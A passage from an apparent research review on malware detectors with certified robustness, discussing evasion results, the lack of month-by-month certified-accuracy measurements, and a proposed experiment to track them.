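Training against one attack gave no useful protection against the other. Training against small pixel changes also didn't protect well against larger ones, since changes four times the size succeeded on 75.9% of malware. The third row looks best for a defender because it shows less evasion by real programs with almost no loss in detection. However, the evasion rates cover only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught, and in one case that was only 54 files.

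Neither study computed certificates for its detectors.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to track the certified accuracy of a smoothing or chunk-voting detector month by month, or to measure it on malware families left out of training. Gibert and colleagues came closest. They tested on the newest files in BODMAS, so their certified accuracy of about 95% for overwriting 1% of a file applies to later malware. But BODMAS covers only about 13 months, and a single figure for the whole test set can't show a trend. Saha and colleagues used collections from 2017, 2020 and 2022 and tested only on the newest, but they also trained on part of it. The test of ERDALT on 550 unseen families measured detection and resistance to particular attacks, not certificates.

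Monotonic detectors need no separate measurement of robustness to additions, because they still detect a program after an attacker adds to it, if they detected the original. The results for MalSets on later apps therefore already measure this robustness.

For the other detectors, certified accuracy can't be higher than ordinary accuracy, so the later scores in EXE-Bench are a bad sign. Certified accuracy could also fall faster than ordinary accuracy. Suppose RS-Del, at a deletion rate of 99.5%, labels a program malicious with 99% of the vote, which certifies 134 bytes. If a later version of the program gets only 90% of the vote, the detector still catches it but certifies only 101 bytes, so the later version no longer counts towards certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes. The growing success of McFadden and colleagues' attack on older detectors suggests that vote margins may well shrink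 like this.

An experiment to measure this could run as follows:

1. Train the detector on files up to a certain date, then fix its threshold and the radii of interest.
2. For each of the next 24 months, draw 1,000 malicious files at random, using the date when a scanning service first received each file instead of the file's own timestamp.
3. Record the share that the detector catches and the share that it both catches and certifies at each radius. Use benign files from the same month to measure false alarms.
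4. Report families that were in the training data separately from new ones.
5. Repeat the experiment with a detector that receives regular updates, and compute new certificates after each update.

With 1,000 files a month, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Certifying all 24,000 malicious files once would take about 430 hours at Huang and colleagues' speed, less than they spent on VTFeed. Chunk voting would take minutes. Collecting files with reliable dates and family names would probably be harder, especially for new families, which may have only a few known members when they first appear.
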